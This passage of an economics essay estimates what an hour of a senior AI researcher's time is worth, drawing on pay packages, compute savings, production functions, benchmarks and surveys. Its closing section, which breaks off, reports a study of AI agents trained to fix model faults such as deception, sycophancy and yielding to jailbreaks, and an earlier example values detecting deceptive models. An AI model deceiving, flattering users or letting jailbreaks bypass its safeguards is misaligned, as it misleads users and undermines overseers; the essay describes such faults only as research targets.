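The 0.14 estimate of ε by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues doesn't fit here, because it describes inventors entering a whole field, and moving from one AI company to another is much easier. Nolan reports that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI and left for Meta a few months later (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), which also suggests that researchers with frontier experience have plenty of choice. The shortfall is therefore probably small for them.

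Some people accept less than they could get elsewhere. 宁 notes that an Anthropic co-founder publicly refused to match Meta's offers. By Nolan's figures, Anthropic still hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for every one who left. They were attracted partly by the prospect of its stock rising, and presumably also by the work. Alignment researchers who turn down better-paid jobs because they care about safety will cost an employer less than their hours are worth.

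Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues find that defensive hiring raises US researchers' pay by more than monopsony lowers it. Their model is fitted to American industry as a whole, so it is better evidence for which way to correct AI pay packages than for how much.

### The best hours carry the price

An employer can't hire a researcher for only their best hours, so it pays for all of them, though a few decisions may justify most of the cost. Suppose Deitke's work is worth $62.5 million a year, and $50 million of that comes from 200 hours spent choosing what to train and how. The other 1,800 hours are then worth about $6,900 each on average, compared with $31,250 for the year as a whole. Rating would normally replace some of those 1,800 hours.

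A famous hire also brings benefits that don't depend on any particular hour of work. Amy Anton, who recruits AI staff for the venture firm Lightspeed, compared such a person to a star quarterback who draws other players to the team (*Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer). Meta's chief technology officer told employees that the premium went to a small number of leadership roles (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). A famous researcher who spends a few hours a week rating will still attract colleagues and lead them.

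How far the marginal hour falls below the average depends on whether a researcher can tell in advance which hours matter. Meetings that settle a training plan are on the calendar, so a researcher can schedule rating around them. Ideas are harder to schedule. If a breakthrough is equally likely in any hour of quiet work, every such hour, including the last, has the same expected value. Most senior jobs include both kinds of work. In the earlier example of a researcher whose fortieth hour is worth $200 and whose average hour is worth $590, the marginal hour is worth about a third of the average, a reasonable guess that isn't based on any measurement.

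### Does competitive bidding remove the gap?

An economist might object that competition should make pay equal marginal value, because if a researcher's work is worth more than the current salary, other laboratories will bid the salary up until the two are equal.

The argument that pay equals the value of one more hour works well for a consultant who sells time by the hour to many clients. If one client offers less than the hour is worth to another, the consultant can switch, and each client buys hours until the next one isn't worth the fee. The argument also works fairly well for ordinary researchers, who have several possible employers and know few secrets. But laboratories bid for a person's whole working week, so competition pushes total pay towards the total value of hiring that person, and one more hour can still be worth more or less than the average hour.

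Competition doesn't remove the payment for denial either, because a laboratory that fears losing someone to a rival will bid more. Benkert and colleagues find that firms are less likely to hoard people they can't use well when they bid simultaneously, when there are many competitors or when the start-up has a strong bargaining position. Star AI researchers are famous and often have several offers at once, so they are more likely than the staff of an obscure start-up to work where they are useful, but the winning bid can still include what the laboratory would lose if a rival hired them.

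Bidders also have to guess what a researcher will be worth. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued in the same Washington Post story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a person who raised Meta's $62.4 billion profit by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million, but that nobody knows how transformative AI will be. A 10% rise for one year is worth $6.24 billion, so a $100 million hire breaks even with a 1.6% chance of causing it. At a 1% chance the hire is worth $62 million, and at 3%, $187 million. No recruiter can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and the laboratory with the most optimistic guess tends to win the bidding.

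### The $31,250 hour, corrected

Two corrections explain most of the difference between Deitke's pay and the value of one more hour of his time. If half of his package pays for what he already knows and for keeping him from competitors, $15,625 an hour is left for his work. If one more hour is worth a third of the average hour, it is worth about $5,200.

Both fractions are assumptions, and other corrections may apply. Let P be the headline hourly rate, f the fraction of the package that Meta expects to pay out, s the share that buys know-how and denial, m the value of a marginal hour as a fraction of the average, and b pay as a fraction of the value the employer receives. The value of the marginal hour is then

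P × f × (1 − s) × m ÷ b.

The $5,200 figure assumes f = 1, s = ½, m = ⅓ and b = 1. It needs no separate factor for superstar economics, provided the hour spent rating would otherwise have gone to work on the same scale. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the marginal hour |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $5,200 |
| Know-how and denial account for none of the package | $10,400 |
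| Know-how and denial account for 80% of it | $2,100 |
| A marginal hour is worth as much as the average | $15,600 |
| A marginal hour is worth a tenth of the average | $1,600 |
| The package pays out half its headline value | $2,600 |
| Pay is 80% of the value received | $6,500 |
| The researcher works 3,000 hours a year | $3,500 |

The estimate changes much more when the assumptions are combined. If the package pays out half, know-how and denial account for 80% of it, and a marginal hour is worth a tenth of the average, one more hour is worth about $310. That rises to about $39,000 if the whole package pays for hours of equal value and pay is 80% of what the work is worth. The value of the marginal hour relative to the average makes the largest difference, and a laboratory could learn something about it by asking its researchers what work they would drop to make time for rating.

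Half may be too large a share for know-how and denial in Deitke's case. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes the recipient of the reported $250 million offer as the co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. He did not come from one of Meta's largest rivals, so he probably brought fewer of their secrets than a researcher from OpenAI would have. If the share were a quarter, his marginal hour would be worth about $7,800.

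Know-how and denial may account for very little of the roughly $1,000 an hour that a more typical senior researcher costs. If a marginal hour is again worth a third of the average, it is worth about $330, or $420 if the laboratory pays 80% of what the work is worth.

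## Pricing the hour by the capabilities research it could produce

The estimate of $330 to $420 for a typical senior researcher's marginal hour is based on pay, so any error in the pay figure carries over to it. A second estimate can be based on what researchers produce. Capabilities research suits this because some of its results can be valued in dollars. For example, a researcher who makes a model cheaper to train or run saves compute, whose cost appears in company accounts. Many people who could rate alignment research could also do capabilities research, so that research is part of what a laboratory gives up when they spend time rating.

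Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a new training method cuts that spending by 1%, or $100 million a year. If ten researchers spent a year developing the method, working 20,000 hours in total, each hour produced an average of $5,000 in annual savings.

### A 1% saving at today's scale

Compute bills have outgrown the $10 billion in the example. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent another $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, by the figures of Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth much more:

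- $9.863 billion × 4 quarters = $39.45 billion a year
- 1% of $39.45 billion = $394.5 million
- $394.5 million ÷ 20,000 hours = about $19,700 an hour

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. That spending would make an hour of a senior researcher's time worth $25,000.

The compute saved may be worth more than its average price, because a laboratory that needs less compute can drop its most expensive contracts first. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of costlier short-term computing. A laboratory can also keep the compute and serve more customers. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, or $1.72 for each dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. But some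 of that compute went to research, which brings in no revenue until later, so the ratio is a poor guide to what one more dollar of compute would earn.

The savings from a more efficient method also grow with spending on computing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* traces the company's spending from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Nearly all of its commitments are for computing. A method that saved 1% of the $451.6 billion would be worth about $4.5 billion.

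Few methods last that long. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms that suited GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, might work poorly for the much larger GPT-4. Few methods cut the whole bill either, because a better way to train a model saves nothing on answering customers' questions unless it also produces a smaller model that is just as capable.

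Research and training probably account for a large part of Anthropic's bill, though. According to a chart in R&D World, the company's research and development costs were $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. Its entire staff cost $3.152 billion in the same period, so at least about $6.6 billion of the research cost went to other things, presumably mostly compute.

### How many hours a 1% saving takes

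No laboratory publishes how many hours its researchers spend on each improvement, but a rough figure can be derived from algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of this rate. A common estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is that the compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year.

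If the compute needed falls threefold a year at a steady rate, it falls by 1% every 3.3 days. If, as before, a third of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are researchers, then about 1,770 people work 3.5 million hours a year, or roughly 32,000 hours in 3.3 days. The round figure of 20,000 hours was therefore not far off. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, with a 1% saving worth $394.5 million in each.

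| Yearly progress | What the estimate covers | Researcher-hours for a 1% saving | Average saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 88,000 | $4,500 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, the largest models | 39,000 | $10,200 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 32,000 | $12,200 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 28,000 | $13,900 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 15,000 | $25,600 |

Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which supports the estimates in the middle of the table. The tenfold estimate is the most recent, but data on the compute used for models since 2024 are poor.

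At $12,200 an hour, an average researcher would save Anthropic $24 million a year. That researcher costs the company about $1.9 million a year, assuming researchers cost twice as much as other staff. Either Anthropic underpays its researchers more than tenfold, or only part of the savings comes from their time.

### Ideas that others would have found

Much of a laboratory's progress comes from outside, through published papers, rivals' products and new hires who already know a competitor's methods. The estimates of algorithmic progress cover the whole field, so they include these improvements. If half of Anthropic's progress would have reached it from outside, each hour of its own researchers' work produced $6,100 of value.

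The other half would mostly have come later anyway. If a researcher finds a method in March that a colleague would have found in September, the early discovery is worth six months of savings. As a rough guide to the lag between developers, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best model with downloadable weights scores about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This compares whole models in one field, and a single idea can spread much faster or slower. Counting six months of savings instead of a full year reduces the $6,100 to about $3,050.

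When a rival copies a method, the laboratory that found it still needs less compute, but it loses its advantage because competing laboratories can then cut their prices and pass most of the saving on to customers. A laboratory that expects its rivals to copy an idea quickly will therefore value the hour that produced it less, although society gains as much or more from the idea.

### When $100 million is cheap

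In a 2025 podcast interview, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann argued that $100 million over four years is cheap for the value one person can add to a business of this size. The package comes to $25 million a year, or 0.06% of Anthropic's current spending of $39.45 billion, so a researcher would cover the cost by making the company's compute 0.06% more productive. Covering Matt Deitke's reported package would take a 0.16% improvement, and covering the largest version of the offer that Andrew Tulloch refused would take 0.63%.

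Avi Goldfarb starts from profit instead, arguing that someone who raised Meta's profit by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. His approach allows for discoveries that lead to new products, which Mann's estimate based on saved compute leaves out. But Mann's estimate needs less guesswork, because a laboratory can measure how much compute a new method saves.

Both arguments are good reasons to hire someone, but neither helps much in pricing one more hour. Suppose a researcher on Mann's package finds one method in four years, and it saves 1% of Anthropic's compute for a year. The saving is almost four times the package and averages about $49,000 an hour over 8,000 hours. An hour of rating costs the company that much only if it makes the discovery proportionately less likely. The average also attributes the whole saving to the researcher, who needed colleagues and a great many chips to test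 the idea.

### What one more hour adds when compute is limited

A production function describes how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu treat research effort, F, as the output of research compute, K, and research labour, L:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 2% more chips per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits output.

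The marginal product of labour is the extra research that one more unit of labour yields while compute stays the same. To find it, write ρ for (σ−1)/σ and S for the sum inside the square brackets, so that F = S^(1/ρ). Differentiating with respect to L gives

∂F/∂L = (1/ρ) × S^(1/ρ−1) × (1−γ)ρL^(ρ−1).

The two ρ's cancel. Since S = F^ρ and 1−ρ = 1/σ, the rest simplifies to

∂F/∂L = (1−γ)(F/L)^(1/σ).

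Adding labour without compute lowers F/L, the research done per unit of labour. When σ is small, the exponent 1/σ is large, so the value of an extra hour falls steeply.

The formula needs a value for γ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory buys its inputs at the lowest cost, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research grows when the laboratory uses 1% more of it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The share is probably lower at Anthropic. It would be only 32% of first-half research costs even if every employee were a researcher, and it may be about 16% for researchers alone.

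If the labour share is a third, 1% more hours yields about a third of 1% more research, so one more hour is worth a third of the $3,050 average, or about $1,000. If the share is 16%, one more hour is worth about $490.

A value of $1,000 matches what an hour of a typical senior researcher's time costs. The match is weak evidence for the figure, because the two discounts that produced $3,050 were guesses and using the labour share assumes that the laboratory already spends sensibly on researchers. The $1,000 is also the value of a typical researcher's average hour. An hour from a senior researcher who sets the direction for others may be worth more, but rating mostly replaces the least valuable hours of a researcher's week. If one of those hours is worth a third of the average, the figure drops to about $330.

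To see how a shortage of compute changes the value, start with one unit of compute, one unit of labour, γ = ⅔ and an hour worth $1,000. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes F = 1/(⅔ ÷ K + ⅓ ÷ L). Now double the labour:

- At K = 1 and L = 1, F is 1 and the marginal product is ⅓.
- At K = 1 and L = 2, F is 1 ÷ (⅔ + ⅙) = 1.2.
- The marginal product is then ⅓ × (1.2 ÷ 2)² = 0.12.
- The hour is worth $1,000 × 0.12 ÷ ⅓ = $360.

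Doubling the number of researchers produces only 20% more research, because they spend much of their time on ideas that have to wait for chips. The table shows what one more hour is worth for other values of σ, assuming that each unit of research stays worth the same amount.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under $2 | nearly $0 | $3,370 |
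| 0.5 | $360 | $20 | $2,250 |
| 1 | $630 | $215 | $1,590 |
| 2.58 | $850 | $640 | $1,210 |

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold each year, and its workforce has grown about 2.7-fold each year. More compute per researcher makes each hour more valuable, as in the last column. But the models have also grown, so each realistic experiment now uses more chips.

Meanwhile, AI agents are adding research labour very quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If agents do the same work as people, they move the laboratory closer to the column for ten times the labour. Agents also use chips that could have run experiments.

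A tool that makes each researcher twice as productive doubles the laboratory's labour, as doubling the number of researchers would, but each human hour then supplies two units of labour. At σ = 0.5 that hour is worth 2 × $360 = $720, so the researcher's time still loses value. At σ = 1 it is worth about $1,260, because there is enough compute to use the extra productivity.

### Can researchers replace compute?

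The value of σ is hard to guess from how research works. A careful researcher can replace some compute by picking better experiments or testing an idea on a small model first. But someone eventually has to test the idea on a large model, and careful thought can't substitute for that run.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory buys research effort as cheaply as it can, the formula implies that

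ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. Suppose chips halve in price while wages stay the same, and the laboratory responds by using four times as many chips per researcher. Then σ is ln 4 ÷ ln 2 = 2. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation to 27 yearly observations and found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate an extra hour keeps most of its value when compute is short.

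Whitfill and Wu then redefined compute as research compute divided by the compute used to train the laboratory's models. A larger frontier model needs larger experiments, so the number of chips may matter less than how many near-frontier experiments they can run. If the two amounts of compute are equal, the laboratory can run one full-size experiment, or 1,000 if experiments at a thousandth of the size are just as informative.

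With this definition, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, an extra researcher adds nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

The two definitions give opposite answers from the same spending history because they price compute differently. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute over the decade. Under the first definition, the price is that of a unit of computation, which became much cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share implies that laboratories were substituting towards compute. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because the models grew so quickly. Spending a larger share on compute as it became more expensive implies that laboratories found it hard to replace.

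Whitfill and Wu see a reason to doubt the higher figure. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, but doing so removed the effect entirely. The lower figure also has a serious weakness. They had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though the second version was meant to study that number.

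A later estimate of OpenAI's spending casts doubt on the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. That is nine units of experiments for each unit of training, compared with one third of a unit in Whitfill and Wu's data. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio of experiments to training would not change the estimate of σ, but an error that shifted over the years would bias it.

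The labour data are rough as well. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites. Both joined Cunningham's team for the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings on substitution inconclusive.

Other recent work leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within research as complements, with σ between 0 and 1. It leaves experimental compute out of its model but acknowledges that compute could hold up progress. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track the share of their research spending that goes to capital instead of people. This would help, but a rising capital share could mean either substitution or a bottleneck, depending on how the price of an experiment had changed.

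A laboratory could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but consider it expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would work better with larger changes. With a labour share of a third, doubling the researchers raises output by 20% if σ is 0.5 and by 30% if σ is 2.58, and few managers could tell those increases apart. Having ten times as many researchers would raise output by 43% in the first case and more than triple it in the second.

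Until someone runs such a test, a σ between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable working range for valuing an hour. Choosing experiments better may substitute for some compute, but large models still need large tests. With σ in that range, if AI agents doubled the labour available while compute stayed fixed, the $1,000 hour would be worth $360 to $630.

### When a model chooses experiments better than an expert

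Choosing good experiments is one way labour can replace compute, and AI models have become good at it. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal, published in October 2026, to measure this part of research taste separately from programming. A model or a human expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, and the same AI coder runs them in both cases. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on one H100 AI chip. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

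The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline by a factor of 2.3, and would presumably have beaten a typical expert by more.

A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Jaffe and Sherburn valued the experts' time at $119 an hour, so an expert's run took about 75 hours at most. The model replaced an hour of expert time on these tasks for about $4. A senior researcher costs a frontier laboratory $1,000 an hour, so 75 hours of their time would cost $75,000.

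The opportunity cost of an hour of a researcher's time is at most the cost of replacing the researcher for that hour. If a researcher stops choosing experiments to rate proposals, and a model chooses them better for $4 an hour, the laboratory loses no more than $4 per hour, even though the research itself may save millions.

However, a sensible laboratory will already have given such work to models, and its senior researchers will work on what the models do badly. Those hours may have become more valuable, because a model that needs less compute for the same result has much the same effect as a larger supply of chips. If everything a laboratory ran became 2.3 times as efficient, the $1,000 hour would be worth about $2,570 at σ = 0.5 and $1,260 at σ = 2.58.

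The gain applies only to work that still needs a person. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. So senior time could become more expensive for a while, then much cheaper once models can do the remaining tasks.

TasteVal provides little evidence of how near that point is, because its tasks are unusually easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random error, and each task needs only one chip. A researcher who picks a poor experiment soon finds out and tries something else. An experiment at a frontier laboratory may occupy thousands of chips, and the team often has to invent its own measure of success.

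When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its multiplier would drop from 2.3 to about 1.1, roughly level with the best experts. The change wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and it overstates the models' disadvantage because the experts in the baseline could see their scores throughout.

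The models were weak at checking whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to confirm a result. On a single chip, a false improvement wastes a few hours, but in a large training run it could waste millions of dollars.

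Humans and models differed less in originality than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they borrowed from published work. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most combined known methods, so attempting anything else within 40 chip-hours may bring little reward.

The benchmark also gives every participant the problem to solve. Senior researchers are valuable partly because they decide which problems deserve a year of work and billions of dollars of compute, and TasteVal does not measure that ability. The $4 replacement cost is a fair price for an hour that would have been spent tuning an experiment with a clear metric, but $1,000 may be far too low for an hour that would have been spent choosing the laboratory's next research direction.

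## What an hour of alignment research is worth

The people best able to rate alignment research mostly do alignment research themselves, so an hour spent rating usually displaces an hour of that research. Alignment research is harder to value than capabilities research. If a capabilities method cuts a laboratory's compute bill by 1%, the saving appears in its accounts. The benefit of a method that stops a model from deceiving people is harder to see there, because much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who pay the laboratory nothing.

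### Benefits the laboratory can't charge for

Suppose a new way to detect deceptive models lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $1 million on average. If the method took 1,000 hours to develop, each hour was worth $1,000 to society. But if the laboratory would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, each hour was worth $100 to the laboratory, and it would pay no more than that if it cared only about profit. Economists call the other $900 an externality, an effect on people outside the transaction.

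The gap grows with the size of the accident, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion would bear at most 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

Laboratories still have commercial reasons to pay for some of this work, since customers want models that do as they ask. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists both assessments of models before release and research on the risks of more powerful future systems. Pay is probably closest to the work's full value for work on current products and furthest below it for work on future dangers.

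### Whether faster progress is a benefit

For people who think faster AI progress raises risk, pay for capabilities research, by contrast, overstates its value to society. Anthropic's researchers work roughly 3.5 million hours a year, if they make up a third of its staff. Suppose a year of their work brings dangerous systems one month closer, and the lost month of preparation raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The expected harm is $1 billion, or about $290 per hour. That offsets most of the $330 that a typical researcher's marginal hour is worth to the laboratory. If the chance rose by 0.02 points, the hourly harm would exceed $330.

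The opposing view is that delay also deprives people of large benefits. Even the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, which describes a fund for alignment research, lists medical breakthroughs and sustainable energy among the possible benefits of AI. If people outside the laboratory would gain $10 billion from having better AI a month sooner, each hour of capabilities research is worth about $2,900 to them, ten times the harm in the first calculation. Better models can also help with safety research, and a careful laboratory that slows down may let a careless one take the lead.

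Nobody has measured the extra risk or the extra benefit, and modest changes in either reverse the answer. The disagreement affects who should do the rating. Someone who thinks progress is too fast would take rating hours from capabilities researchers, provided they judge alignment work well enough, because society loses little when they do less research. Someone with the opposing view would put the loss at well over $330 an hour.

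### What alignment researchers earn

Anthropic's early 2026 advertisement offers a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, or $175 to $250 an hour, plus stock. If a recruit's stock costs the company as much as the average employee's did in the third quarter of 2026, about $415 an hour, the total is $590 to $665 an hour before benefits and payroll tax. That is around the bottom of the $600 to $2,000 range for senior researchers at frontier laboratories.

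Non-profits now pay similar salaries but have no stock to offer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertises $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff and is open to paying exceptional researchers much more. METR's *Careers* calls its base salaries competitive with those of top AI laboratories. An earlier METR advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, so the bottom of the range has risen by about 80% and the top by 38%, although the two jobs are not identical.

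Government pays less. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) gives an expected salary of £85,000 to £95,000 for work on whether evaluators can still trust their tests of advanced models. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. This adds about £12,800, because only £44,195 of the salary is base pay and the rest is a technical allowance. At an assumed $1.35 to the pound, the total comes to $66 to $73 an hour. The institute's highest level pays £145,000, or about $112 an hour with the pension.

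Fellowships last a few months and mostly train newer researchers. Anthropic pays its Fellows $3,850 a week. MATS, a non-profit that matches fellows with mentors from AI laboratories and elsewhere, pays $6,400 a month for a 12-week programme in early 2027 and covers housing, meals and travel.

| Position | Yearly pay, or yearly equivalent | Per hour at 2,000 hours | Per hour at 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
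| Alignment researcher at a frontier laboratory, without stock | $350,000 to $500,000 | $175 to $250 | $117 to $167 |
| Technical staff at a non-profit | $285,548 to $503,116 | $143 to $252 | $95 to $168 |
| Top level at a government institute, with pension | $224,000 | $112 | $75 |
| Advertised government role, with pension | $132,000 to $146,000 | $66 to $73 | $44 to $49 |
| Fellow at a frontier laboratory | $192,500 | $96 | $64 |
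| Fellow at a training non-profit, without housing and meals | $76,800 | $38 | $26 |

Part of the difference in pay comes from people accepting less for work they believe in. Suppose a researcher turns down $1,000 an hour at a frontier laboratory and takes $250 at a non-profit. If the jobs are otherwise the same, the satisfaction of the work and the good she expects to do are together worth at least $750 an hour to her. The non-profit's accounts show only the $250. Other people at the same non-profit may have given up much less, because they never had the larger offer or because they wanted freedom to publish.

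When many qualified people want to do a job for its own sake, an employer can fill it without raising pay, however valuable the work is. Some employers may also keep pay low by mistake. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has funded much alignment research. *A Framework for Thinking About the EA Labor Market* argues that many people in the movement resist raising salaries because they confuse willingness to work for low pay with fitness for the job. An employer who makes that mistake loses able researchers who can't afford to take a pay cut.

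### Asking employers what a loss would cost

Since pay is a poor guide to value, several surveys have asked employers directly how much their hires are worth. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, surveyed leaders of effective altruism organisations, including some that work on AI safety. It asked them how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to their organisation or anyone else, for three more years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one.

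A year later the medians had risen to $3 million and $450,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Three working years are 6,000 hours, so the 2018 figures convert as follows:

- $3 million ÷ 6,000 hours = $500 an hour for a senior hire
- $450,000 ÷ 6,000 hours = $75 an hour for a junior hire

An organisation that loses someone also stops paying them, so the value of their work is these sums plus their pay. If the senior hire's salary were $100,000, an hour of their work would be worth $550 in total.

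Among the 27 people who answered for senior hires, the 10th percentile was $380,000 and the 90th was $20 million, or $63 to $3,333 an hour. A change in the question may explain part of the increase between 2017 and 2018. The 2017 question was about a hire arriving three years later, while the 2018 question was about an existing employee having to stop work for three years.

Typical senior hires in the survey were chief executives and directors of operations or research, so the $500 isn't specific to alignment. Another question in the 2018 survey was closer to alignment research. Respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder, should pay to add one person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Over a 20-year career of 40,000 hours, that is only about $63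 an hour.

But the median respondent would have given up two good hires in two years' time for one now, which implies that each year of delay reduces a hire's value by about 29%. At that rate, a whole career is worth about 3.4 years of work done immediately, or 6,800 hours, and the $2.5 million comes to about $370 an hour. 80,000 Hours had serious concerns about the answers on delay, so the $370 is no more reliable than the $63.

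80,000 Hours soon grew more sceptical of these estimates. Its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) said that mistakes had probably inflated them, since most people seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. It advised readers not to rely on them when choosing a career.

Even a carefully considered answer could be high for reasons unrelated to the person's work. An organisation that raises money easily has little use for another donation, so it would demand a very large one to make up for losing someone. If an extra dollar is worth only ten cents to it, $3 million makes up for a loss of $300,000, or $50 an hour. The answers also include the trouble of finding and training a replacement, which isn't needed when a researcher spends an hour rating.

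A newer survey, the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, separated some of these effects. The research organisation Rethink Priorities worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism to question 25 people at a meeting of leaders of the effective altruism movement. On average, respondents valued filling a senior role, compared with leaving it empty, at $1.45 million, and getting their first choice for the role instead of their second at $455,278.

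These questions set no time limit. If respondents had three years in mind, the two averages come to $242 and $76 an hour. The $242 figure is more relevant to rating, because no second-choice candidate fills in for a researcher who is away for an afternoon. It is far below the $1,233 an hour implied by the 2018 average of $7.4 million, but Rethink Priorities notes that the earlier question barred the employee from working for anyone else. Respondents also found the 2024 questions hard, and the organisers had chosen attendees mainly for decisions about the movement's branding and funding.

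None of the surveys gives a reliable price for an hour of alignment research. The most usable figure is perhaps the $500, taken as a rough average for senior staff in 2018. If a marginal hour is worth a third of the average, as assumed earlier, it is worth about $170 plus a third of the person's pay.

### What funders pay for a year of research

A funder who pays for research presumably expects it to be worth at least what it costs, so grants offer a more practical test. The Alignment Project, now closed to applications, offered grants of up to £1 million. Spent entirely on researchers, £1 million would cover nearly ten researcher-years at the pay and pension of the advertised government role, about £103,000 a year, but fewer than three at the top of METR's advertised range. The average grant may be much smaller.

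Compute can cost as much as the researcher. Anthropic gives each Fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, or $90 an hour, which brings the total cost of a researcher to about $372,500 a year, or $186 an hour. MATS allows up to $16,000 a month for compute on its technical tracks. At that maximum, a researcher costs $268,800 a year, or $134 an hour, before housing, meals and the mentors' time.

When a researcher stops to rate something, someone else can still use the compute. The price of the lost hour should therefore include the compute only if it would sit idle.

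### When agents can do the displaced work

Some alignment research has become cheap to replace. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults that existing tests can measure. The faults include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

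Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one H200 AI chip and submitted it for scoring. They could see one another's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

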